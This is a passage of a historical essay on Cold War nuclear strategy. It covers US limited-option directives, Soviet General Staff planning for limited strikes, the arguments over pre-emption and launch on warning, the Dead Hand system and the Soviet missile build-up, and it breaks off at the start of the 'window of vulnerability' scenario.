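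Carter replaced NSDM-242 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. The earlier directive had asked for a range of prepared strikes, and PD-59 also required the armed forces to be ready to improvise. They were to find targets during the war, strike them, assess the damage and strike again, a cycle that officials called "look-shoot-look". The targets could include Warsaw Pact armies on the move. A reserve of the weapons most likely to survive would allow the war to continue for days or weeks. Carter (1980) wrote in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* that the aim was to convince any adversary that no plausible outcome would count as a victory, and to preserve the possibility of bargaining to end the war if deterrence failed.

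William Odom, the military aide who drafted much of the policy, thought rapid escalation was unlikely. He expected leaders to realise how vulnerable they were and how few weapons they had, and to spend days or weeks looking for targets worth hitting. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited but still helped write the policy.

### Escalation control

The theory behind these directives, known as escalation control, was that the United States could use nuclear weapons to persuade the enemy to stop. In outline it had five steps:

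1. The president chooses a few targets and sets limits that the enemy can recognise, such as the number of weapons, the area or the type of target.
2. He tells Moscow that the attack is limited.
3. American forces hit the chosen targets and hold back the rest of their weapons, so that whatever the Soviet leaders value most survives as a hostage.
4. The president pauses to let them reconsider.
5. They stop, or reply within similar limits, and the two governments bargain over how to end the war. If they go further, he moves to a larger option.

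Dornan, Earle and colleagues (1978) set out the conditions for a limited attack in *War Termination Concepts and Political, Economic and Military Targeting*, a study for the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The attacker had to communicate its limited intent precisely, and do so before striking. It could not destroy any city of 100,000 people or more, incapacitate the central leadership, or knock out any part of the economy that would need more than ten days to restore essential services. It also had to avoid anything that might reasonably look like an attempt to disarm the other side. They warned that great numbers of people could die even within these limits.

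For the theory to work, Soviet commanders also had to count the incoming weapons correctly during an attack, receive the American message, and believe it. They needed a chain of command that still worked and could fire a few missiles instead of all of them. And they had to care more about saving what had survived than about striking before the next American attack.

PD-59 made some of these conditions harder to meet. It aimed the first American response mainly at military and control targets, including command centres, although planners could delay attacks on the political leadership. When the policy leaked, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left "to turn off the war" if the United States destroyed Soviet command centres.

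American officials had little evidence that Moscow would help keep a nuclear war limited. In 1969 General Richard Yudkin, who promoted limited options in the Air Force, acknowledged that any nuclear use would create pressure for an all-out attack, but he believed that the resistance to launching one would hold "in the USSR as well as the U.S." Kissinger told colleagues in August 1973 that the Soviets would be "looking for excuses not to escalate". At the same meeting William Colby, who ran the CIA, replied that they could escalate through a misunderstanding or by misreading what they saw. General John Meyer, who commanded the American bombers and land-based missiles, doubted that they would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. An early Pentagon study also found that US command centres lacked the survivability and capability to run a limited nuclear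 war.

### Snyder's argument

Kissinger and Yudkin assumed that the Soviet leadership would respond to a limited strike much as they themselves would. Snyder traced Soviet ideas about nuclear war to historical, institutional and political factors.

History had made the Soviet Union insecure. Russia had suffered repeated invasions, and a surprise attack in 1941 had nearly destroyed the Soviet state. Officers brought up on that experience learned to seize the initiative and were reluctant to stake their country's survival on an enemy's restraint.

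Institutions then preserved these lessons. In the United States, civilian analysts, many of them economists, had developed the theory of limited war as a form of bargaining. Soviet officers had a near monopoly on strategy and on the secret information needed to discuss it. They treated nuclear war as a military problem, and no comparable group of civilians could teach them to see it as a negotiation.

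The country had a long tradition of authoritarian rule. Its leaders were used to controlling events from the centre and had little practice in relying on unwritten understandings with rivals.

In Snyder's account, Soviet strategists preferred to limit damage unilaterally, by destroying as many enemy weapons as possible as early as possible. Under American doctrine, the two sides would limit damage together, each sparing some targets and trusting the other to do the same. Snyder predicted that Soviet decision-makers might therefore not observe American notions of restraint in choosing targets and weapons. An American president who fired a few missiles and expected a measured reply might not get one.

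Snyder attached three caveats to his prediction. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deep-rooted beliefs might change slowly with technology and other circumstances. And doctrine would not be the only influence on Soviet leaders in a nuclear crisis, since the situation would also create incentives for some actions and constraints on others. These caveats are sensible, but they make the prediction very hard to refute. Even if the Soviet Union had observed American limits, that would have been consistent with the claim that it might not. A fairer test is whether the General Staff planned for restraint at all, and if so, how soon after it acquired the means and the motive.

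### Gray's warning, and a cultural argument for the opposite result

Gray (1981), in *Nuclear Strategy and National Style*, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union each had a distinctive national style in nuclear strategy, rooted in its history and society, and that in a war the two styles might interact "with possibly fatal consequences for the United States". American officials thought of escalation as bargaining, but Gray thought that the idea of "a process of escalation" was a product of Western culture and that the Soviets would treat nuclear war "as war pure and simple". If an American president fired a few weapons to send a message and then paused, Soviet commanders who thought the war had begun could use the pause to strike with every useful weapon.

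Gray blamed American culture as much as Soviet culture. Like Team B, he thought that America's safety behind two oceans had left its leaders unprepared to take the conduct of such a war seriously. Lawyers and elected politicians skilled in domestic politics made American policy, while the Soviet leaders had survived Stalin's purges and nearly lost a war on their own territory. He recommended that American planners attend as much to protecting their own country as to destroying Soviet assets. That would have made the United States less dependent on Soviet restraint, but it would also have brought American planning closer to the Soviet habits he described.

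Gray inferred what frightened people would do from what Soviet doctrine taught, the same weakness that undermined Team B's account of Soviet confidence in victory. National differences could also support the opposite conclusion. In *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*, written for RAND, Strauch (1976) agreed that flexibility was not a Soviet strength. But he expected collective decision-making in Moscow to be more stable and conservative than decision-making in Washington, where much would depend on the president. A cautious, elderly leadership that decided collectively might have been slow to take drastic action, even if its own doctrine called for it.

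### What the General Staff planned

Western opinion was divided on whether the Soviets had limited nuclear options. *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development* (McConnell 1985) described a widespread view that Moscow was reluctant to recognise thresholds in a nuclear war and therefore had no such options, but the drafters of PD-59 accepted that it already had them. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading Soviet specialist, thought that officials were putting too much weight on Soviet military writing. He pointed out that Soviet analysts who read American military writing could easily conclude that Washington had limited options and believed in victory.

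The interviews that Hines conducted after the Cold War show that the General Staff did plan for limited nuclear war. Until the mid-1970s, its main scenario for a major war had two periods, a massive nuclear exchange and then land operations to exploit the results. From 1976 it gradually introduced a scheme with four:

1. conventional operations
2. limited nuclear strikes
3. full-scale nuclear exchanges
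4. a concluding period

From 1978, Soviet officers debated how to answer selective American strikes in Europe. In some scenarios Soviet forces matched the American attack, and in others they launched more or fewer strikes, so that 20 American strikes might be answered with 15 or 30. The officers thought the best reply was an equal number of strikes against similar targets, chiefly military ones such as troop formations, airfields, control centres and missile fields. General Danilevich, the General Staff's long-serving adviser on doctrine, described one package of eight missiles, six for Europe and two for the continental United States. It was meant to ensure that a limited nuclear war would not spare the United States.

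The Soviet Union also had the technical means for limited strikes. General Makhmut Gareev, who worked on training and doctrine in the General Staff from 1974, said that in the early 1970s the country had replaced a command system that could release only massive strikes with one that could launch from individual sites.

All this planning was for replies, and Danilevich and Gareev both said that the Soviet Union never discussed or rehearsed starting a selective exchange. Danilevich said that the General Staff expected the limited phase to last several days at most, and he admitted that the officers closest to the planning had no idea whether they could carry it out or what would result. Hines found no evidence that the Soviets planned to trade a series of limited strikes with the United States. Gareev rejected the tit-for-tat exchanges that he believed NATO had in mind.

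Other witnesses denied that such planning had gone far, or knew nothing of it. Vladimir Dvorkin said that, to his knowledge, his rocket forces institute had never examined a scenario with selective strikes. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former first deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said they had neither planned nor exercised such strikes. Vitalii Kataev, who spent 18 years in the defence department of the party's Central Committee, had attended top-level meetings that considered selective options. He said the party and military leaders there never accepted selective use, even of tactical weapons.

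These accounts can all be true. The General Staff, which kept most things to itself, could have done the same with its studies, and political leaders could have heard the idea and rejected it. But the disagreement matters for judging how real the options were. The rocket forces would have had to fire the two missiles at the United States, and Korobushin said they had never practised anything like it. Danilevich is also the only source for nearly all the detail about the four periods, the size of the replies and the eight-missile package. Gareev supported the general picture but thought that Soviet planners seriously considered limited strikes only within a theatre such as Europe.

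A CIA study of August 1974 had anticipated much of this. It predicted that the Soviets would probably develop some ability to conduct limited nuclear operations in Europe or against China, whether or not they believed a war could be kept limited. It also said they were less likely to adopt the idea of limited operations for intercontinental strikes.

Kataev at first repeated the party's position that a single warhead on Soviet territory would bring a "full response". Hines then described an attack that Korobushin claimed the Americans had practised in the mid-1980s, in which three missiles hit separate military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East and did little other damage. He asked Kataev whether Brezhnev and the small group around him, given how they behaved under stress, would really have launched the whole arsenal in response. Kataev struggled with the question and, after a long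 pause, said, "I just don't know."

The question was a leading one, and Kataev could only guess at the answer because Soviet leaders never had to make the decision. But few people outside the Politburo were better placed to guess. He also told Hines that the threat of massive retaliation was mainly meant to strengthen deterrence, and that after a real selective strike the leaders would simply have met to decide what to do. This account is closer to Strauch's cautious committee than to Gray's picture of war pure and simple.

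### Twenty strikes, worked through

Suppose that NATO is losing a conventional war in Germany and fires 20 nuclear weapons at Soviet airfields and troops in Eastern Europe. The General Staff's three possible replies look fairly similar, since even the largest would use a tiny part of the Soviet arsenal. The differences become important if the exchange continues. If each side answers the other's last strike with $r$ times as many weapons, the $n$th reply contains

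$$20\,r^n$$

weapons. The table shows the results for replies of 15, 20 and 30.

| First reply | Ratio $r$ | Fifth reply | Tenth reply | Total used by both sides after ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 77 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 152 | 1,153 | 3,420 |

No Soviet officer described a rule like this, and real commanders would not have followed one so mechanically. But the arithmetic shows why an observer can learn so little from the first reply. An American general who sees 30 explosions cannot know whether Soviet leaders intend to answer every strike with one 50 percent larger or to reply once and stop. Even if the reply were equal in size, the war would continue until one side chose not to answer.

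Much of this example supports the view that the rivalry made the two sides alike. By the late 1970s, Soviet officers, like American planners before them, were asking how many weapons to use, against which targets, and whether to match or exceed the last blow. They preferred the proportionate reply that Kissinger had hoped for. The timing also supports this view, since the limited phase entered Soviet planning two years after NSDM-242 and within a few years of parity and the new command system. The interviews don't establish which of these prompted the change, but it was much faster than Snyder's caveat about slowly changing beliefs would suggest.

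The eight-missile package is better evidence for Snyder. Replying to 20 weapons with eight was restrained in number. But NATO's 20 weapons had all landed in Eastern Europe, and two of the eight Soviet missiles would land in the United States. To Americans, the line between a war in Europe and an attack on their own country was probably the most important limit, and the Soviet plan deliberately crossed it. The Soviet list also included targets, such as missile fields and control centres, that a limited strike under the American definition would have had to treat with great care. A Soviet commander could have thought his reply was restrained while an American president saw it as the start of the attack that limited options were supposed to prevent.

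Geography explains the Soviet response as well as culture does, so the response isn't strong evidence of culture. A limit that confined nuclear war to Europe would have spared the United States and left the Soviet Union next to the battlefield. Danilevich said that Soviet officials feared even a tactical nuclear exchange might hit Soviet territory. Any government in that position would have had a reason to reject the American limit, whatever its officers had learned about the German invasion of 1941.

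The Soviet refusal to plan for starting a limited nuclear exchange has a similar explanation. Brown told Hines that Moscow had no need for limited options because it had the stronger conventional forces in Europe. A side that expects to lose a conventional war gains from threatening to use a few nuclear weapons, while a side that expects to do well gains from insisting, as Soviet spokesmen did, that using a few would lead to the use of thousands. If the conventional balance had been reversed, each government might well have adopted the other's doctrine.

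Culture more plausibly explains the deep Soviet doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited. *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War* (Warner, 1989) found that Soviet doctrinal writing showed an interest in limiting nuclear use but rejected the idea of a highly limited nuclear war. Lecturers at the General Staff academy had warned between 1973 and 1975 that limited use would not last long, and officers still believed this after they added the limited phase to their plans. But in Washington, Brown, Colby and Meyer had similar doubts, so the doubt did not depend on a Soviet military education. Washington differed in that its sceptics lost the argument over policy.

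Both governments also had trouble turning ideas about limited war into plans their forces could carry out. In Moscow, one group of staff officers studied selective strikes while the rocket forces held no exercises for them. In Washington, presidents asked for small options, but target planners kept producing massive ones. Edmund Muskie, Carter's secretary of state, learned of PD-59 from the newspapers. Divisions within each government explain these problems better than culture or competition does.

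### Would Soviet disbelief have mattered?

Schlesinger answered critics who said that Moscow would never accept American limits. He told Hines in 1991 that he had hoped the Soviets would not escalate after selective American strikes. But if they refused to believe that a nuclear war could stay limited, he said, the expectation of all-out war would deter them from provoking those strikes.

This is a good argument about preventing war. Snyder could have been entirely right about Soviet beliefs, and the American options could still have made Moscow more careful. But the argument depends on Soviet leaders thinking that an American president would actually fire the first few weapons, and a president is more likely to do so if he believes he can keep the war small. The threat is therefore most convincing when Americans believe a nuclear war can be kept limited and Soviet leaders do not. Once the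 first weapons have gone off, that combination is also the most likely to produce the disaster Gray described, in which the president waits for a signal from Soviet leaders who think the time for signals has passed.

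## Pre-emption, launch on warning and retaliation

A president who fires a few missiles and then waits is assuming that the rest will survive the wait. Silos cannot move, and an enemy who destroyed them first would remove much of the country's ability to retaliate. Planners in both countries saw three ways around this problem: pre-empting, launching on warning, or building forces that could survive an attack and retaliate.

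The choice between pre-emption, launch on warning and retaliation depended on information as well as weapons. Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, for instance by dispersing its bombers. It leaves time to pre-empt, but the enemy may only be taking precautions. Tactical warning comes from radars and satellites that detect missiles already in flight, and it leaves only minutes to respond. A government that waits until the attack has landed can be certain it has happened, but may have few weapons left to fire.

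### Pre-emption in the American war plan

The United States had a pre-emptive option from its first integrated war plan, SIOP-62, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) published the official histories of that plan and its successor. SIOP-62 was essentially a single attack on 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Its 16 options differed mainly in how much preparation time the forces had. The first launched the bombers and missiles already on alert immediately, while the last assumed 28 hours to launch everything.

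SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. It had five main options, two of them pre-emptive and three for use after tactical warning. SIOP-63 defined a pre-emptive attack as one launched on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an impending Soviet or Chinese attack on the United States or its allies. Under that definition, the United States could strike first to protect West Germany even if it did not face an imminent attack itself.

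By 1971, three of the five options were pre-emptive. The largest pre-emptive option used about 4,200 weapons and the largest retaliatory option about 4,000, according to Burr (2005), so they differed mainly in when the weapons would be launched.

President Kennedy had already concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us" after officials told him that the Soviet reply to an American pre-emptive attack could cause 30 million casualties in the United States (National Security Archive, 2019). Pre-emption nevertheless remained an option in the plan, even after a 1971 study for the National Security Council found that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force and so could do little to limit the damage at home.

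### American arguments about launch on warning

Launch on warning met more resistance in Washington. Around 1960, National Security Council planners pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled, and they doubted that the United States should fire them based on a warning system alone. According to a witness, Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, was furious when General Bernard Schriever, who ran weapons development for the Air Force, used launch on warning to justify a new satellite. McNamara said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if he had to buy 10,000 missiles to make sure enough survived.

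Launch on warning had more support among Air Force officers. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to keep American missiles from getting out. They thought firing on warning was the best military answer, but "politically unacceptable". The political objection had merit, because false alarms were common. In 1969 a White House analyst found that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false. He expected the satellites then in development to produce perhaps one false alarm a year.

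US early-warning satellites gave nearly 30 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack, about twice what the older radars offered, and had made launch on warning practical by the early 1970s. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who became the best-known critic of the practice, recalled rehearsing it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before it became a formal option in the war plan. A 1978 Pentagon study stated that the capability might help deterrence, but that a president who could decide to retaliate in a few minutes "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

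Planners added a launch-on-warning option in October 1979 under the name "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the two terms interchangeably, although Strategic Air Command sometimes used the new one for a launch slightly delayed to confirm the attack. William Odom, who worked for Brzezinski on the White House national security staff, wanted the option cancelled. He thought the warning system could not show whether the missile fields were really under attack. Many of the targets were Soviet silos that would be empty by then. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy the warheads of the second. On 9 November 1979, a few weeks after he wrote this, American warning systems falsely reported a Soviet attack. The false alarm only partly supported Odom's view of the system, because other sensors showed that the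 report was wrong.

Neither Carter nor Reagan adopted launch on warning as policy. Carter's PD-59 treated it as a capability to keep ready. Reagan's 1981 directive said the United States would not rely on it in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about whether it would do so. Creating that uncertainty was probably the main use of launch on warning. In a scenario that Pentagon analysts examined that year, strikes on the American command system came only three and a half minutes after the first Soviet submarine missile broke the surface, which was too little time to assess the attack, decide and send an order.

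### Why Soviet officers wanted to strike first

In the 1960s the Soviet Union could not have launched on warning. General Danilevich told Hines that crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach its warhead, while an American missile would arrive in half an hour. The first missiles based in silos could stay fuelled for only two days before crews had to drain and refurbish them, and even a fuelled one took 20 to 30 minutes to launch.

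Riding out an attack looked little better. Soviet silos could withstand a pressure of about 28 pounds per square inch. Between 1964 and 1966, the General Staff tested full-size silos by using buried explosives to simulate ground-level nuclear explosions. In some kinds of ground, an explosion a kilometre away could push a silo three metres out of the earth. One American warhead would typically disable two silos that stood less than two kilometres apart.

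Surviving missiles would also need an order to fire, and only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' institute put the figure at 10 percent.

Pre-emption was the only option likely to get most of the Soviet missiles off the ground. An American general with the same equipment would have been just as tempted to strike first.

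The memory of June 1941 strengthened the preference for pre-emption. Commanders who had fought in the Second World War tended to see retaliation as waiting passively for another German invasion. Mozzhorin, the missile institute director, recalled Grechko saying that he did not intend to repeat the mistakes of 1941 by waiting to be hit on the head. Mozzhorin was Grechko's opponent in the argument and may have made the remark blunter. But Igor Illarionov, who was an aide to Ustinov for almost 20 years, also thought that Grechko did not believe in retaliation. Illarionov pointed out that striking first went against the official Soviet policy of not starting a nuclear war.

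Sources disagree about whether pre-emption was ever Soviet doctrine. Danilevich said it was doctrine throughout the 1960s. Burr and Savranskaya write that it was never part of official doctrine. They add that Kosygin, the prime minister, forbade officials even to discuss it and also opposed launch on warning. The General Staff may have planned for pre-emption even though its political leaders did not want to hear about it. If so, Kosygin's dealings with his officers were much like McNamara's with Schriever.

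Soviet officers also thought they had evidence that the Americans would strike first. Satellite photographs showed American silos with relatively thin covers, close to one another and to their control centres. The General Staff concluded that missiles deployed this way were not meant to survive an attack, so they had to be first-strike weapons. This was the same kind of mistake that Team B made about Soviet missiles, though the conclusion was not entirely wrong. Viktor Surikov, a deputy director of Mozzhorin's institute, said that Soviet intelligence had also learned of an American plan to attack Soviet strategic forces on strategic warning, and the SIOP did contain such an option.

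### The quarrel over survivable missiles

By the mid-1960s some Soviet specialists wanted missiles that could survive an attack. Mozzhorin argued for stronger silos, but the defence ministry and the ministry that built the missiles preferred to spend the money on more missiles. At a meeting in 1966, the deputy defence minister for construction complained that the cost of better protection would pay for another 72 launchers. Mozzhorin retorted that he could build even more out of wood. Ustinov, Brezhnev and the head of the commission that oversaw the arms industry sided with Mozzhorin, and work on stronger silos went ahead. After Grechko became defence minister in 1967, however, he blocked strengthening silos beyond 28 psi, and in 1968 he cancelled a mobile missile programme.

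A dispute over the Soviet missile force was known in the missile industry as the "small civil war". According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), the issue was whether to keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which in effect limited the Soviet Union to striking first, or replace them with missiles suited to retaliation.

The Soviet debate over nuclear doctrine came to a head in July 1969, when the Defence Council, the small body of party, military and industrial leaders that settled defence questions, met at Yalta. The council was considering a 15-year weapons plan and a choice between two new missiles, which NATO called the SS-17 and the SS-19. Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who led the Academy of Sciences and had influence with Brezhnev, told the council that the choice was fundamentally about doctrine. He wanted a force that could strike back after an American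 attack, because that would deter the Americans from attacking.

The council accepted his argument but ordered both missiles instead of choosing one. Mozzhorin and Illarionov, who attended, remembered the meeting as a turning point. Mozzhorin said it had in effect made deterrence the doctrine, and Illarionov said it led to the adoption of launch on warning. Podvig, who also interviewed a former director of the rocket forces' institute and an official of the arms-industry commission, likewise found that the advocates of a second-strike force had won. Grechko, however, delayed the results.

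Soviet officials soon hinted at the new thinking to Americans. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, the leading Soviet specialist on the United States, surprised a member of Kissinger's staff by saying that each side would launch its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack rather than wait to be hit. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, made a similar point in April 1970. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should rely on fallible sensors when deciding whether to launch. The question annoyed General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, who told an American general that a military man ought to know the answer. Ogarkov assumed that American officers shared his view, as many at Strategic Air Command did.

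### From hours to minutes

The Soviet Union still had to build what the council had approved. By the mid-1970s, its newer missiles stayed fuelled and could launch about a minute after the order. According to General Korobushin of the rocket forces, a command from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Crews could also change targets within minutes, which mattered because American silos would be empty by the time a Soviet reply arrived. Danilevich said the reply would go to cities instead.

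How much these changes mattered becomes clear from the time a leader would have had to decide:

$$T_{\text{decide}} = T_{\text{warning}} - T_{\text{report}} - T_{\text{order}} - T_{\text{launch}}$$

Lecturers at the General Staff academy taught that the high command should learn of an attack within three or four minutes. Suppose it took four minutes, and Soviet radars gave 15 minutes' warning, as the early American ones did. If a missile needed 20 minutes to launch, the high command would have had to give the order nine minutes before it learned of the attack, even if the order traveled instantly. If the missile needed one minute and the order took Korobushin's 13 seconds to arrive, the high command would have had nearly ten minutes to decide. Satellites that gave 30 minutes' warning would have raised that to about 25 minutes.

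The warning system was the last part to arrive. The Soviet Union completed its first network of warning radars by the end of the 1970s. Its warning satellites began limited operations in 1978 and entered full service in 1982. Hines's witnesses dated the ability to launch on warning to the mid-1970s, which looks early given these dates. Hines's own chronology allows for the late 1970s. Specialists still disagree about how far the Soviet Union came to rely on launch on warning. Blair argued that it became central to Soviet strategy, while Podvig argued in 2019 that the Soviet Union had no such posture.

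Soviet missile silos improved less than the witnesses remembered. Vladimir Dvorkin of the rocket forces' institute told Hines that some missile facilities of the 1970s could withstand about 5,700 psi. Podvig's figures, from papers Kataev kept from his years in the party's defence department, show that the strongest silos could withstand 1,500 psi. Only 24 percent of silos were that strong in 1979, and 41 percent could withstand no more than 150 psi. Even so, Podvig calculates that about 300 of the 1,398 missiles would have been available for retaliation after an American first strike that year, enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country.

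Missiles that survived in their silos might still not receive the order to launch. Kalashnikov's estimate of 2 percent, applied to the same force, would mean 28 missiles. His estimate and Podvig's use different methods and may not describe the same year, but the gap shows why an officer could trust the new silos and still doubt that retaliation would work.

### The renunciation and the doubters

Soviet teaching changed before the warning system was complete. The academy lectures of 1973 to 1975 ruled out a pre-emptive attack on the United States and called for launching a reply before the American warheads landed. Danilevich described a more open strategy in which pre-emption, launch on warning and retaliation were all available. Korobushin, Illarionov and Tsygichko said that launch on warning was the preferred choice. According to Danilevich, the Soviet Union had renounced pre-emption by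 1980 because the arsenals had grown and Soviet leaders better understood what nuclear war would do. Burr and Savranskaya attribute the decision to Brezhnev.

According to the interview record in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Surikov told Hines in 1993 that the basic Soviet posture had been pre-emption. He described launch on warning as a much less attractive fallback because it let the Americans fire their whole arsenal. He also said that truly knowledgeable people did not trust the missiles, the launch systems or the communications to work after an attack. He insisted that the Americans planned to strike first in a crisis to limit the damage to themselves, and told Hines that if he denied it he was either ignorant or lying. Hines conceded that the United States had done that kind of analysis.

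Surikov, though, was a missile engineer, not a General Staff officer. His account of what the staff privately intended is second-hand, but it is the most direct evidence available that officers went on planning to pre-empt. An episode from the early 1980s gives it some support. Ustinov, by then defence minister, asked Dvorkin's institute whether Soviet missiles could destroy American silos by flying a low, fast path over the pole, which would have cut the warning time. His question suggests that he had not entirely ruled out pre-emption. The institute found that this flight path would ruin the missiles' accuracy and advised against planning for it.

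Soviet spending records, however, suggest that the government did not mean to rely on pre-emption. Podvig found that the Soviet Union put heavy effort into missiles that could launch after nearby nuclear explosions, electronics that could withstand radiation, and missiles that moved by road or rail. It dropped a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much better at destroying silos. A frightened leadership could still have fired first, but a government that relied on doing so would have had little reason to spend so much on making its missiles survive an attack.

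Hines concluded that pre-emption remained possible in a crisis, especially if the political leaders were weak. That seems right, and pre-emption would not have required a secret doctrine. Soviet officers doubted that an ageing leadership could decide within minutes, and the fear of an American first strike was real. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* describes records showing that Soviet military leaders feared a pre-emptive Western attack during the 1983 war scare. Among Western analysts, Nathan Leites of RAND had come closest to this view in 1982, when he judged that Soviet leaders doubted they could pre-empt successfully and leaned towards launching under attack.

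### Dead Hand

An American strike that killed the Soviet leadership might have prevented retaliation, however many Soviet missiles survived. Soviet engineers dealt with this problem in two stages.

The Soviets began with command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These sat outside the main missile fields in silos that, according to Hines's sources, could withstand about 3,400 psi of blast pressure. On launch, each missile would climb into near space and broadcast firing orders to a particular group of ICBMs, so the orders did not depend on cables the enemy could cut. The United States had a similar system.

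The second stage was an automatic trigger, known as Dead Hand. As Kataev described it, the system could not start a war by itself. In an extreme crisis, leaders who expected to die would first have to remove a central block. After that, if sensors near a command missile detected the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density of a nuclear explosion, the missile would launch, and the ICBMs would follow without any further human decision.

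Witnesses agree about the trigger's design but not about whether the Soviet Union ever put it into service. Kataev and Korobushin said it did. Surikov, who said he had helped design the trigger, told Hines that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it and that it "was never realized". Danilevich agreed that the Soviet side had stopped work because the device was too dangerous and unreliable. Surikov also named Korobushin as the general who had advised Akhromeev to reject it. Either Korobushin told Hines that a system he had helped to stop was working, or Surikov did not know that the army had gone ahead with it.

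The existence of the command missiles is well established, but that of the trigger is not. Kataev told Hines that the missiles were operational by the mid-to-late 1970s, but his own files, in Podvig's tables, first list them in 1984, as six of a group of ten missiles. The tables give no information about the trigger. Hines thought that the Soviet Union had very probably deployed the command missiles and had designed the trigger, possibly as far as a prototype. Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga believed that the automatic version entered service.

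Whatever happened to the trigger, it addressed a problem both governments faced: how to retaliate if an attack cut their forces off from the leadership. American commanders in the field had advance authority to fire in that case. The Soviet proposal would have let sensors trigger the launch instead, but only after the centre had enabled them. Political leaders who distrusted independent generals might well prefer this, and it fits Snyder's account of Soviet central control. But if Akhromeev did reject the trigger, the idea also had opponents among Soviet officers.

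### Capability, memory and a common set of options

By the early 1980s the two countries had much the same choices.

| Option | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt | In the war plan from 1960 and never removed | Preferred in the 1960s, renounced by about 1980, perhaps kept in reserve |
| Launch on warning | Practical by the early 1970s, a formal option from 1979 | Accepted in principle in 1969, practical by the late 1970s |
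| Ride out the attack and reply | In the war plan from 1960 | Approved as an aim in 1969, but officers continued to distrust it |

Most of the change in Soviet doctrine followed changes in capability. Officers favoured pre-emption when their missiles took hours to prepare and stood in weak silos, and they moved away from it as launch times fell and silos improved. The shift took about a decade from the Yalta meeting, too fast for a cultural belief that is supposed to outlast a generation. However, the academy stopped teaching strategic pre-emption years before the warning satellites were available, which suggests that the leaders' fear of nuclear war also had some influence.

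The memory of 1941 probably delayed the change by a few years, mostly through Grechko, who held back stronger silos and mobile missiles until the early 1970s. But he also had the support of ministries that wanted the money for more launchers. Other Soviet leaders drew different lessons from the war. Ustinov, who had run arms production from 1941, and Brezhnev, who had served at the front as a political officer, both supported missiles that could survive a surprise attack. The United States had also entered the war after a surprise attack in 1941, yet McNamara rejected launch on warning.

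The Soviet dislike of riding out an attack is better evidence for the influence of culture, because it persisted after hundreds of Soviet missiles could have survived one. But Soviet officers also had practical reasons for it, since their communications were poor and they depended on land-based missiles. McNamara could wait to retaliate because the Soviet Union could not find US submarines.

Moscow formally gave up pre-emption and Washington did not. This is the biggest difference left in the table, and it is contrary to what Team B would have predicted. Burr and Savranskaya suggest that Soviet generals would have remained worried if they had read the American war plans. Those plans would have given them a more current reason to fear a surprise attack than the memory of 1941.

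## The Soviet missile build-up of the 1970s

The missiles that Moscow built after its 1969 decision to prepare for retaliation alarmed Washington more than the vulnerable ones they replaced. The new missiles sat in stronger silos, and the most important of them carried several warheads that could hit different targets. A government that expected to lose many missiles to a first strike would want several warheads on each survivor, but so would one that planned to destroy American silos before their missiles could be launched. Washington could count the Soviet missiles by satellite but could not tell from the count which purpose they served.

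### Why Washington saw a plan to win

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) are separately aimed warheads carried on a single missile. The United States deployed them first, and by the mid-1970s its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, according to Podvig. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. The SS-17 carried four warheads, the SS-19 six, and the SS-18 eight and later ten. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on them. In 1974 American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 7,000 to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s.

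Many Americans inferred the purpose of the programme from its size. In the CIA's Team B report, Pipes and his colleagues argued that the "scope and vigor" of Soviet programmes left little doubt that Moscow wanted as much superiority as it could get. They thought the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. They also complained that US intelligence agencies assessed each Soviet weapon separately and so missed the weapons' combined significance.

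The agencies moved some way towards this view. In their January 1977 estimate, they noted that Soviet programmes had not slowed after Moscow gained a recognised deterrent and rough equality with the United States. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, quotes a similar complaint from Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, that Soviet defence budgets had risen whether American budgets rose or fell. If Moscow had simply been reacting to Washington, it should have slowed its build-up when American spending fell.

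Hines recalls that American analysts also treated the stronger silos as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. Because the Soviet Union had built more missiles than silos, they concluded that it intended to reload the silos and fire again. A February 1983 estimate projected how many spare missiles it would have.

### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s the worry had narrowed to a specific scenario. Critics of SALT II, the arms agreement that the two governments concluded in 1979, described it roughly like this:

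1. The Soviet Union fires about 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs and destroys about 90 percent of the American ICBMs in their silos.
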